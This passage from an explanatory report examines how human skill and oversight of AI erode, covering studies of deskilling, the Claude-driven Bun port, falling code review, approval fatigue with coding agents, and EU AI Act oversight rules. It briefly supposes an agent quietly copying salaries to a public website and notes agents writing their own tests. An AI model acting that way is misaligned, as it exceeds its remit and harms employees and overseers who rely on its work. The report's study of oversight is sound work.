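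That conclusion rests mostly on small groups of pilots. To confirm it for other work, researchers would have to test the same people before and after a machine takes over, both on doing the task and on finding errors planted in the machine's output. Gan and Gan, who propose tracking people's work and their unaided performance over time, note that existing evidence does not establish whether a change in practice causes a change in a person's later ability to detect errors. Aviation and nuclear regulators already require recent practice, but this protects oversight only if people practice the skills that oversight requires. A hospital that tested its doctors on images the AI had already marked could find them all competent without learning that they had stopped finding growths the AI left unmarked.

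## Studies of whether newcomers learn skills that machines perform

The experienced pilots and doctors in the studies of skill loss learned to do the work themselves before a machine took over part of it. The old job trained the first overseers, so nobody had to plan or pay for their training. Their successors may start with the machine already in place, a worry Bainbridge raised about process plants.

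Never-skilling is harder to detect than deskilling because a trainee who never learned a skill has no earlier results to compare with. The researchers in the Polish colonoscopy study could compare doctors' results with their own earlier ones, but a study of trainees needs a second group of newcomers who learned without the machine. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, add a third danger in medical training, "mis-skilling", in which trainees learn something wrong and mistake it for competence. They cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than they would have without one, and their confidence no longer matched how often they were right.

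### Learning a programming library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomized trial with 52 programmers as part of research at the AI company Anthropic. The programmers had to use Trio, ready-made Python code that helps a program do several things at once, which none of them had used before. In one task, they wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program ran. In the other, they retrieved records and handled the missing ones.

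Half the programmers could use a chat assistant capable of writing correct code for both tasks. The rest had only the instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the tasks, then took a quiz without AI on finding errors, reading code and understanding how Trio works. Shen and Tamkin chose these skills partly because people need them to check AI-written code. They left out questions on writing code because AI or a web search can easily correct syntax mistakes.

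The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI typically ran into three errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, while those in the AI group typically ran into one.

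The AI group took about 23 minutes and the group without AI about 25, a difference that could easily be chance, although four people without AI ran out of time on the second task. In an earlier pilot, the AI group was clearly faster, but several people without AI got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin gave everyone syntax hints in the main trial, and the clear advantage in speed disappeared. Some people also spent up to 11 minutes in total talking to the assistant.

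Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
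| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, about the same as the programmers without AI. The other 12 averaged about 33 percent. Asking for explanations may have protected the first group's learning, but people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or better programmers. The highest average also comes from only two people.

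Participants in the trial spent an hour learning one new tool, Trio, and 48 of the 52 had already been programming for at least four years. The trial therefore can't show whether someone who learns the whole trade with AI will be a worse programmer five years later. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents that write whole programs, because the programmer has even less to do. But someone who needed Trio for a job might go back and learn what they had missed.

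### Do later trials agree?

Bergh and Vassar (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, found a similar pattern among 55 computer science students. Those with ChatGPT scored 89 percent on three programming tasks, against 69 percent for those with web search. But when both groups answered questions about the tasks from memory, the ChatGPT users scored 41 percent against 53, and two days later 39 against 52. The two groups forgot at about the same rate, so the ChatGPT users seem to have learned less. However, some of the questions were about details of the students' own solutions, and students who hadn't written the code had less to remember.

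An employer who saw only the finished code would have thought the ChatGPT users were the better programmers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people did worse on their own afterward than their performance with AI suggested.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), by contrast, found evidence that AI can help students learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, they gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored about 7 percentage points higher on a test they then took without it. A week later they were still about 4 points ahead, though that smaller gap could be due to chance. No one broke the rules on the second test, but a few more students in the AI group than in the other group did on the first,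 which might account for about a fifth of the initial gain.

Incentives may explain part of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes told students that their pay depended on their performance, while Shen and Tamkin paid programmers a flat fee and told them to finish as fast as they could. Many workplaces probably resemble the second arrangement. The skills also differed. A student can learn facts about gene editing from a good explanation, but finding errors in code may take practice.

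Most of the AI users in Contractor and Reyes's trial worked with the chatbot, and only 9 percent had it do the work for them. Graders rated this group's essays far above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when the same students wrote without help.

Some trials suggest that what people gain from AI depends on what they already know. In *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, Autor registered a trial of an AI tool for drafting patent claims. Contractor and Reyes report that senior lawyers later did better work without the tool, while junior lawyers did not. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were worth learning from. But *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that less-educated adults kept a modest benefit after losing access to AI, and that having used AI harmed neither education group.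 The follow-up came straight after the task, so it provides little evidence about lasting skill.

### The Stanford review

AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review published in November, tries to make sense of such conflicting results. In it, Walker, Fesler and colleagues found that only 52 of the 1,686 papers in their collection met their standard for testing cause and effect. AI seemed more likely to help students learn when it explained new material than when it produced the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* and stressed that almost all the uses came with caveats.

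In the best-known trial of AI that does the work for students, about 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practiced mathematics with either unrestricted access to GPT-4 or no access. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with GPT-4 did 48 percent better in practice but 17 percent worse on a later exam without it. Another version that gave hints prepared by teachers instead of answers largely avoided the loss, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

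Walker and colleagues also describe a trial in which American college students learned more when they got the answer and an explanation immediately than when a chatbot began with hints. This suggests that a teaching tool should not always hold back the answer, and that the quality of the explanation may matter more than the delay.

Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments and found a modest average gain in learning. That average may not apply at work, because many experiments in this field test tools designed or restricted to help people learn, while an assistant at work usually exists to get the job done. Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) also reports an audit that found serious flaws in earlier attempts to pool research on AI in education.

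The review also found no evidence on whether learning gains last over the long term, since the lasting gains it describes were measured only three days to a week later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) draws on records of 10,419 people who practiced on a competitive programming site between 2018 and 2025. People whose practice looked more like AI use improved more slowly, except those who had made the teams for two elite contests. These are correlations, and people who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often.

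### Surgical trainees and robots

For *Shadow Learning* (2018), Matthew Beane, a researcher at the University of California, Santa Barbara, compared how trainee surgeons learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery during years of real training at five hospitals. He watched 94 operations totaling 478 hours, then interviewed surgeons and trainees at another 13 leading teaching hospitals, as he describes in IEEE Spectrum's *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022).

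In open surgery, trainees learned by gradually doing more of the operation. In robotic surgery, the senior surgeon controls the instruments from a console and can do much of the work that once required a second person. As a result, trainees got "ten to twenty times less practice," Beane told UC Santa Barbara. Some had only five or ten minutes at the controls, according to InsideHook's *Med Students Are Not Getting Trained Well in Robotic Surgery*.

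Beane estimated that at most one in five trainees at top hospitals were learning robotic surgery successfully. Some of these had specialized in it early, to the detriment of the rest of their training. Others spent their spare time practicing on simulators and watching videos of operations. A few operated with little supervision on cases at the limit of their ability, which gave them good practice but presumably put patients at greater risk. Beane called these practices "shadow learning" because they went against the normal rules of training.

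Beane based his estimate of one in five on observation and interviews rather than a standard test of the trainees' skill. He did the fieldwork before 2018, and hospitals may have improved their training since. His finding that trainees lost practice is better supported, because he could see who was at the controls.

The surgical robot reduced trainees' practice because the expert needed less help. AI could do the same in an office if it lets a senior accountant finish the work without an assistant, which would fit the payroll evidence of weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. In *Young doctors struggle to learn robotic surgery* (The Conversation, 2018), Beane warned that organizations may not know how their people are actually learning. A hospital could count everyone who completed its program as a qualified robotic surgeon, although most of them had barely operated.

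### Fewer computer science students

People can also not learn a skill because they never start training. In fall 2026, enrollment in computer and information science fell by 12.4 percent at four-year American colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent in graduate programs, according to preliminary figures in the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026).

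The number of new students may have fallen much more sharply than total enrollment. If a four-year program normally takes 100 students a year and only the entering class shrinks, a 12 percent fall in total enrollment means that about 50 students entered. But some of the decline may come from students changing subjects, so the national figures can't show how many fewer people started.

The Clearinghouse does not give a cause. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions uncertainty about AI in technology fields, the cost of college, and limits on federal loans for graduate students. Cost alone is a weak explanation for the undergraduate decline, because total undergraduate enrollment rose slightly and enrollment in health subjects grew. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) links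 the undergraduate decline to slower hiring of entry-level programmers, which could have causes besides AI.

The decline also follows a long boom. MarketWatch (2026) reported that the number of computer science undergraduates at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville rose from 291 in 2015 to 672 in 2024, then fell to 555 in 2025. That is still nearly twice the 2015 figure. If the decline continues, there will be fewer people trained to check software in the 2030s, but there may still be more than there were a decade ago.

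### Which skills can newcomers safely skip?

Past worries about lost skills were often wrong. Edutopia's *Powerful Studies to Read on Artificial Intelligence* points out that calculators did not destroy mathematics. Compilers freed most programmers from writing machine code, and later programmers built much larger programs without learning it. Never-skilling is harmless if nobody needs the skill, and teaching it anyway wastes time.

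Calculators and compilers have some advantages over current AI systems as replacements for a skill. They follow fixed rules and rarely make mistakes, and people can catch many of those mistakes without the old skill, for example by running a program on a case where they know the answer. A small number of specialists who still understand machine code can maintain the compilers that everyone else uses. An AI system, by contrast, may give a convincing wrong answer after getting a hundred similar questions right, and the person checking it may have no simple way to tell.

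A skill may also be useful because learning it teaches people something else. For example, calculating trajectories by hand prepared the ENIAC women to find the machine's faults. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers probably learned to find errors by making them. Remembering syntax seems easier to give up, since everyone in the main trial got syntax hints and the programmers without AI still averaged 67 percent on the quiz.

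The best test would be whether people who never learned the skill catch as many of the machine's mistakes as people who did. Researchers could randomly assign newcomers to train for a year with or without AI, then ask both groups to check the same AI output containing 20 known errors. If each group found about 18, newcomers could safely skip the manual work, at least for checking. If the group trained with AI found only nine and the other group still found about 18, the manual work had taught something that checkers need. The output would also have to include plenty of correct work, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

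The test should let both groups use the tools they would have in a real job, including a second AI system to check the first. With that help, a newcomer might do as well as someone who learned to do the work by hand. But two AI systems can make the same mistake, as two human computers did when they worked from the same faulty plan, so the test would need to include errors that both systems miss.

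## Observations of who instructs and checks AI at work

In software, the people who instruct AI are mostly the programmers whose work it has taken over. They decide what to ask of coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands on their own, and whether to accept the result. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31 percent of developers used agents in 2025 and 59 percent in April 2026, though the second survey was smaller. Like the programmers who stopped writing machine code when compilers arrived, today's programmers generally did not have to compete for the new work.

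### The translation of Bun

Jarred Sumner spent a year writing the first version of Bun, a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. In May 2026 he supervised Claude while it translated the whole program, by then 535,496 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a model that Anthropic had not yet released.

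In Zig, programmers must release memory themselves, and Bun kept leaking memory or crashing when they made mistakes. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate each kind of Zig code into Rust, and Claude wrote up the discussion as a guide. A second file set out how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Sumner read both, tried the method on three of the 1,448 files, and then ran up to 64 copies of Claude on the rest. At the peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute in total.

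To read the million added lines in 11 days, Sumner would have had to get through about 95 lines a minute for 16 hours a day, which nobody can do. He read a lot of the new code alongside the original, but mostly he checked the process. Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of new code. They were told to assume it was wrong and could not see the reasoning of the copy that wrote it. When something went wrong, Sumner changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. He accepted the new version once it had passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million checks.

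Sumner estimates that the translation cost about $165,000 at public prices and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it. Anthropic began shipping the Rust version inside its own coding tool, Claude Code, in June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of the tool, which confirms that the translation is in use but doesn't show how well it works.

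Andrew Kelley, who leads the Zig project and has fallen out with Sumner, made the strongest technical criticism in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). He asked why anyone should rely on the tests for a million lines of new code if they had missed so many bugs in the old version. A translation is easier to test, since the new version only has to behave like the old one. Even so, Sumner lists 19 faults that the translation introduced, all of which the team has since fixed.

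One of these faults came from a line that looked the same in both languages. Zig always carried out an instruction inside a certain kind of check, while Rust left both the check and the instruction out of the release version, so only the debugging version worked. Someone comparing the two programs line by line would have had to know that rule of Rust to find the fault. Sumner knew Bun better than almost anyone, so the port is evidence of how much an expert can supervise. A newcomer with the same 64 copies of Claude might have done much worse.

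### Review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their completed pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it goes in.

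Over ten months, the average developer at the company went from 21 pull requests a month to 44, and by the end AI had written about 90 percent of them. The researchers attribute a gain of roughly half to each developer's own use of AI and can't tell how much of the rest was due to AI. The number of pull requests across the company tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
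|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate the increase in code merged without human review. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages hold for those dates, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing at least as much as before but could not keep up with the volume.

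The company did not have to reverse a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes did not seem to need more repairs in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers only reverse changes for faults they have noticed, and the data did not cover outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. Reviewing also helps developers learn what is in a program, so the company may be losing people who could check its code later, even if the code is fine now.

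Of the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, 451 started using AI tools. If all 564 count as displaced workers, that is a move-up rate of about 80 percent, compared with 2 percent for Weinberg's clerks. But that rate leaves out anyone the company would otherwise have hired, and some of the other 113 may have left before the tools arrived. Output rose most among the 42 managers, by about 86 percent when they adopted AI, compared with 27 to 42 percent for engineers at different levels. Some managers seem to have gone back to producing code, whereas Braverman expected managers to do the planning and leave others to carry it out.

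This company paid for unlimited use of AI and had many new projects, where the tools helped most. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives a wider view, covering open-source projects, which publish their code, from 224 organizations that work on AI. It reports that someone other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of changes with no sign of AI. The share was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI, but that gap disappeared in an analysis weighted by contributor. The clearest drop was among "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, whose review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so AI can't account for all of their low rate.

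*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 67.5 percent of the open-source changes people made with AI came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Most of the changes made with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership got approval faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. Their changes may have been small and safe, but a project that approves changes this way relies on the contributor to check the AI's work.

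### How developers watch their agents

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits on what an agent could do, agreed on a plan with it and reviewed the code afterward, but they rarely watched it work. One still read and approved every line, while another described having a "very surface level" understanding of code the agent had written.

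To save time, developers treated passing tests as proof that the code was right and the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done, although either can be wrong. The agent had sometimes written the tests too, so the code and tests could contain the same misunderstanding, much as two human computers could repeat the same planner's mistake.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers using AI agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each. They started from Thomas Sheridan's older account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots, which has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. To fit what the developers did, they had to add waiting for the agent, reviewing finished work, fixing code by hand and updating instructions for next time. They also found reports in online discussions of developers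 handing some of the supervision to other agents.

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 percent of developers had used AI to understand a proposed change or guide their review. Some of the human reviews that He and colleagues counted may therefore have depended on an AI system's explanation of the code. Such an explanation could make a hurried reviewer more effective, but it could also pass the AI's mistake on to the person meant to catch it.

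While working, a coding agent may ask permission to run a command that deletes data or to read a file containing passwords, and a review of the finished code may not reveal either action. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how they review code and how they approve such actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not, perhaps because people who use agents heavily hear about more problems.

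Most of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said agents had lightened their workload, but many found supervising the agents mentally demanding. The survey relied on self-reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, bots and people who had rushed. Across these studies, the developers chose to use agents or had unusual experience with them. They may be better at supervising agents, or more tolerant of the risks, than developers whose employers have only just told them to start.

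### Anthropic's engineers on losing their skills

In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Respondents used Claude in 59 percent of their work on average but still checked its work most of the time, and more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work.

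Some Anthropic employees worried that they were losing the skills needed to supervise Claude. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision", because using Claude well takes coding skills that people may lose by using Claude. One employee worried more about "the oversight and supervision problem" than about losing the ability to code. A senior engineer had learned what a right answer should look like by programming "the hard way", and thought a beginner would need deliberate effort to learn as much. A security engineer described Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only an experienced person would have recognized as a bad idea.

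Others were untroubled. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer," but expected the skills to come back if needed. Another did not think coding would return to the way it was. A few people sometimes worked without Claude to maintain their skills. Several noticed that junior colleagues now took their questions to Claude, which may answer them well but gives senior staff fewer chances to see what the juniors don't understand.

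These are opinions about skill, and nobody tested whether the engineers had got worse at finding mistakes. Shen and Tamkin's later trial gives some support to the worry about people learning something new, but it did not test whether experts lose skill. The answers were not anonymous, and Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people who responded, who may have held stronger views than their colleagues. The models were also much weaker than today's. Even then, Anthropic's usage records showed that the longest run of actions Claude took without human input had risen from about 10 to 21 in six months. If engineers were practicing less in 2025, they are probably practicing even less now.

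### Experts hired to train AI

A computer can often check whether code runs, which lets an AI system learn programming by trial and error. Legal memos and diagnoses are harder to check that way, so AI companies pay professionals to write examples of good work and detailed scoring guides called "rubrics". A rubric for a memo about a broken lease might give points for citing the right law and for noticing that the tenant gave notice too late. Other workers review the rubrics, which the companies can then use to grade thousands of answers during training.

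The best-known supplier is Mercor, a San Francisco company that started in 2023 as a recruitment service. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places doctors, lawyers, social workers and other professionals in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor claims that about 30,000 of them work through it each week.

Advertised pay for training AI varies widely. Malone (2026), in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs*, describes offers of $100 an hour or more for specialists, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering civil rights attorneys $400. The job board AITraining.jobs analyzed its own listings in *The AI Training Rate Card*, which covered 3,988 positions open on December 4, 2026 with a stated rate. It found one company advertising $300 an hour and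 another $24 for American residents in law, medicine and finance. Much of the less specialized work pays less. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project that paid thousands of workers $21 an hour and offered them similar work at $16, according to Ngo (2025), in *World's youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*.

An hourly rate is also a poor guide to income when the work can stop at any moment. Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for an investigation in The Verge and New York magazine. One of them, under the pseudonym Katya, had moved into content marketing for stability but found that AI had automated much of it. The advertisement that first caught her eye offered copywriting from $45 an hour, according to beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy*. A Chinese translation of the investigation,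 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes what happened next.

An AI interviewed Katya for Mercor, which required a background check and monitoring software on her computer. She joined several hundred people writing questions a chatbot user might ask, ideal answers, and lists of what made those answers ideal. She liked the work. Two days later the project stopped, and Mercor then canceled it. At $45 an hour, two eight-hour days would have earned her $720. On a Sunday evening a few days later, Mercor offered her another project, with an online briefing starting in 45 minutes.

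Katya is a displaced worker who got specification work, as the hopeful view predicts, but nobody can yet say how typical she is. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workers as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees who want extra money, and new graduates who can't find work. Only some of them lost work to AI. Futurism mentions a car journalist who lost his job in 2024 and a video editor who joked that she was training AI to take her job someday. Mercor's figure of 30,000 does not measure what share of these contracts go to displaced workers or how often those workers move up.

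The experts have some say over what counts as a good answer, but the customer decides which work to cover. Katya's managers referred only to "the client" and never told her what the project was for. Coverage seems very uneven. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* reports that public tests of AI agents cover 208 of 923 American occupations, including 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Private projects may fill some of those gaps, but a nurse who thinks AI companies are testing the wrong parts of nursing has no obvious way to change that by writing better rubrics.

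### Software by people who aren't programmers

A lawyer or nurse might have more say by building a tool than by helping to train somebody else's. AI agents accept instructions in ordinary English, so in principle a domain expert no longer needs a programmer. There is little evidence that this is happening on a large scale, partly because most researchers in this field recruit developers for their studies and would miss an accountant who built a useful tool at home.

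The closest evidence is from Anthropic, where non-technical employees use Claude Code. About half of their use was for debugging, such as fixing network problems, and 13 percent was for data science. These employees were doing technical work they might once have taken to a colleague, but the figures do not measure how many built a working tool. They also worked at an AI company, where they could ask plenty of engineers for help.

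Other studies show programmers moving beyond their specialty. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), five of the 13 developers observed were working outside their own field, but all 13 had at least three years' professional experience. Park and colleagues' 19 participants included a product manager and a data analyst, but they too needed experience in software development or research to take part. An Anthropic engineer who normally worked on the parts of systems that users don't see did part of the designers' job by using Claude to build a complicated user interface, which surprised the company's designers.

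COBOL's promoters had similar hopes for managers, but managers found that somebody still had to decide what to do about a missing time card. An AI agent can make that decision too. A payroll manager who asks for a payroll program may get one that works, without learning that the agent decided to pay people nothing for days with no card. The manager is well placed to catch this by working out a few people's pay by hand, and might do so more easily than a programmer. But the manager would probably not notice if the agent had also copied everyone's salary to a public website. Wu and colleagues found that even developers often approve an agent's actions without looking closely, and a payroll manager is less likely to understand what the agent is asking to do.

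### Who decides what the system is for

The ENIAC operators worked out how to run a problem, but the army and visiting scientists chose the problems. People who instruct AI now differ in the same way, and a job title such as "AI trainer" does not show how much authority someone has:

| Group | Who chose the purpose | Who wrote the instructions | What the group could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENIAC operators, shell trajectories | The army | Mainly the operators, using the designers' earlier work | The whole calculation, against their own figures |
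| ENIAC operators, hydrogen bomb run | Los Alamos | Physicists, with help from the project's staff | Faults in the machine, but hardly the physics |
| Sumner | Sumner | Sumner and Claude | Samples of the code and the test results |
| Developers in He and colleagues' study | Their employer | The developers, with AI | The code, when they had time to review it |
| Expert contractors | The AI company | The contractors, within the assigned task | Individual answers, but not the system in use |

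Sumner had more authority than any of the ENIAC women. By his account, he chose to attempt the translation, decided how to test it and pressed the button to accept it. The developers in He and colleagues' study had less authority than Sumner. Their chief technology officer set the target, and late in the study the company approved some changes automatically, so a developer could not decide alone to have a colleague read more of the code.

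The contractors most resemble the operators on the hydrogen bomb run, who set switches for equations they could not see. The contractors may have even less control, because the ENIAC women stayed with the machine and could stop it when a number looked wrong. A lawyer who writes a rubric is much like Turing's human computer, who had to explain the job only once. By the time she sees a chatbot misread a lease in a way her rubric should have prevented, her contract has probably ended, and she can complain only as a customer.

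## Models, laws and tests of competent human oversight of AI

A lawyer who can see that a chatbot has misread a lease, but has no access to the system, can't oversee it. Neither can a manager who has a stop button but no idea when to press it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet before their oversight can reliably reduce risk:

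| Condition | What the person needs | How it can be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what the system does, or to limit its effects | Managers lock the controls, as at Lynn, so an operator can't correct a faulty program |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognize a risk and choose a response | A payroll manager doesn't understand what a coding agent is asking permission to do |
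| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention | Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that anyone's mind would wander |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | A company pays its reviewers for each approval |

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, an employer who gives someone the title of overseer without the power or knowledge to do the job can't fairly blame that person. An experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that overseers feel this themselves. People who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to a drone's crash, than people who had one.

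### Does an overseer need the old skill?

The skill that the machine replaced matters mainly for the second condition, and how much of it an overseer needs depends on the task. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish three goals for an overseer: taking over when the AI fails, detecting its errors and deciding whether to override it, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. They rank taking over as the least demanding goal, but it most clearly requires the old skill, because the person has to do the work. An overseer may be able to recognize an error without being able to do the work.

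An organization can also divide oversight among several people. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, while a developer monitors its results over several weeks for signs of decline. The developer does not need to know how to read scans, but someone has to supply correct diagnoses to compare with the AI's. The hospital therefore still needs people who can read scans, though perhaps fewer of them.

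Even people with the right knowledge may not want to oversee an AI. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked psychologists and computer scientists who had graded student tests themselves to oversee an AI system that did so. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's particular weaknesses or concentrate on borderline cases. Some preferred tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which are not necessarily the ones the AI gets wrong.

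AI agents make attention harder to maintain because they keep asking for permission while they work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe how users get "approval fatigue" and stop reading what they approve. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who mostly approve an agent's work get less practice in the thinking that oversight requires. This is Bainbridge's argument applied to agents. Their evidence comes largely from research on older automation and chatbots, so the claim is a reasonable prediction about agents that still needs testing over months or years.

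### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, such as those that grade exams or screen job applicants. Under *Article 14*, as the European Commission publishes it, the company that makes such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, they must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for unexpected behavior
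- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

*Article 26*, also on the European Commission's site, separately requires the organization that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

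The two articles cover power and knowledge fairly well. They do less about attention, because being aware of automation bias doesn't eliminate it. In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found that the bias persisted even after people were trained and told to verify the machine's output. The articles also do not specify how to measure competence. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, which is the problem that the studies of pilots and colonoscopy raise.

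Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this for police, border control, migration and asylum, where a false match could do great harm.

None of these oversight rules applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed in July, postponed them until December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include exams and hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Systems in use before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

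Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies therefore have no agreed standard for competent oversight. The July act also weakened employers' separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI, and they now only have to take measures to help staff learn. Writing software is not on the high-risk list, so the oversight rules probably won't cover most developers who supervise coding agents.

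### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making people trust systems that nobody can check. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and manuals. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can get around the first kind by having an official approve whatever the machine recommends.

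Giving officials real discretion may not help either. Police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled the algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk, but usually to detain people whose risk scores favored release. Some regulators treat frequent overrides as a sign that human oversight is real. Green replies that if an algorithm needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

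His second objection is that these rules shift the blame. After a facial recognition error led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief and the system's three suppliers all blamed the investigators. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. The investigators had made mistakes, but they had not chosen the system.

The evidence about human error is strong for the cases Green examined, but many of them involved predictions that nobody could check at the time, such as whether a defendant would commit a crime in the next year. Programmers, by contrast, can at least run the code. Even with predictions, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green also gives examples of misplaced trust without measuring how often oversight rules cause it.

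Green wants institutions to take more responsibility. According to Sterz and colleagues, he proposes that there be evidence people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. Articles 14 and 26 do not explicitly require such a test. A company could give its overseers training, a stop button and the authority to use it without finding out how many errors they catch.

### A model of lost checking skill

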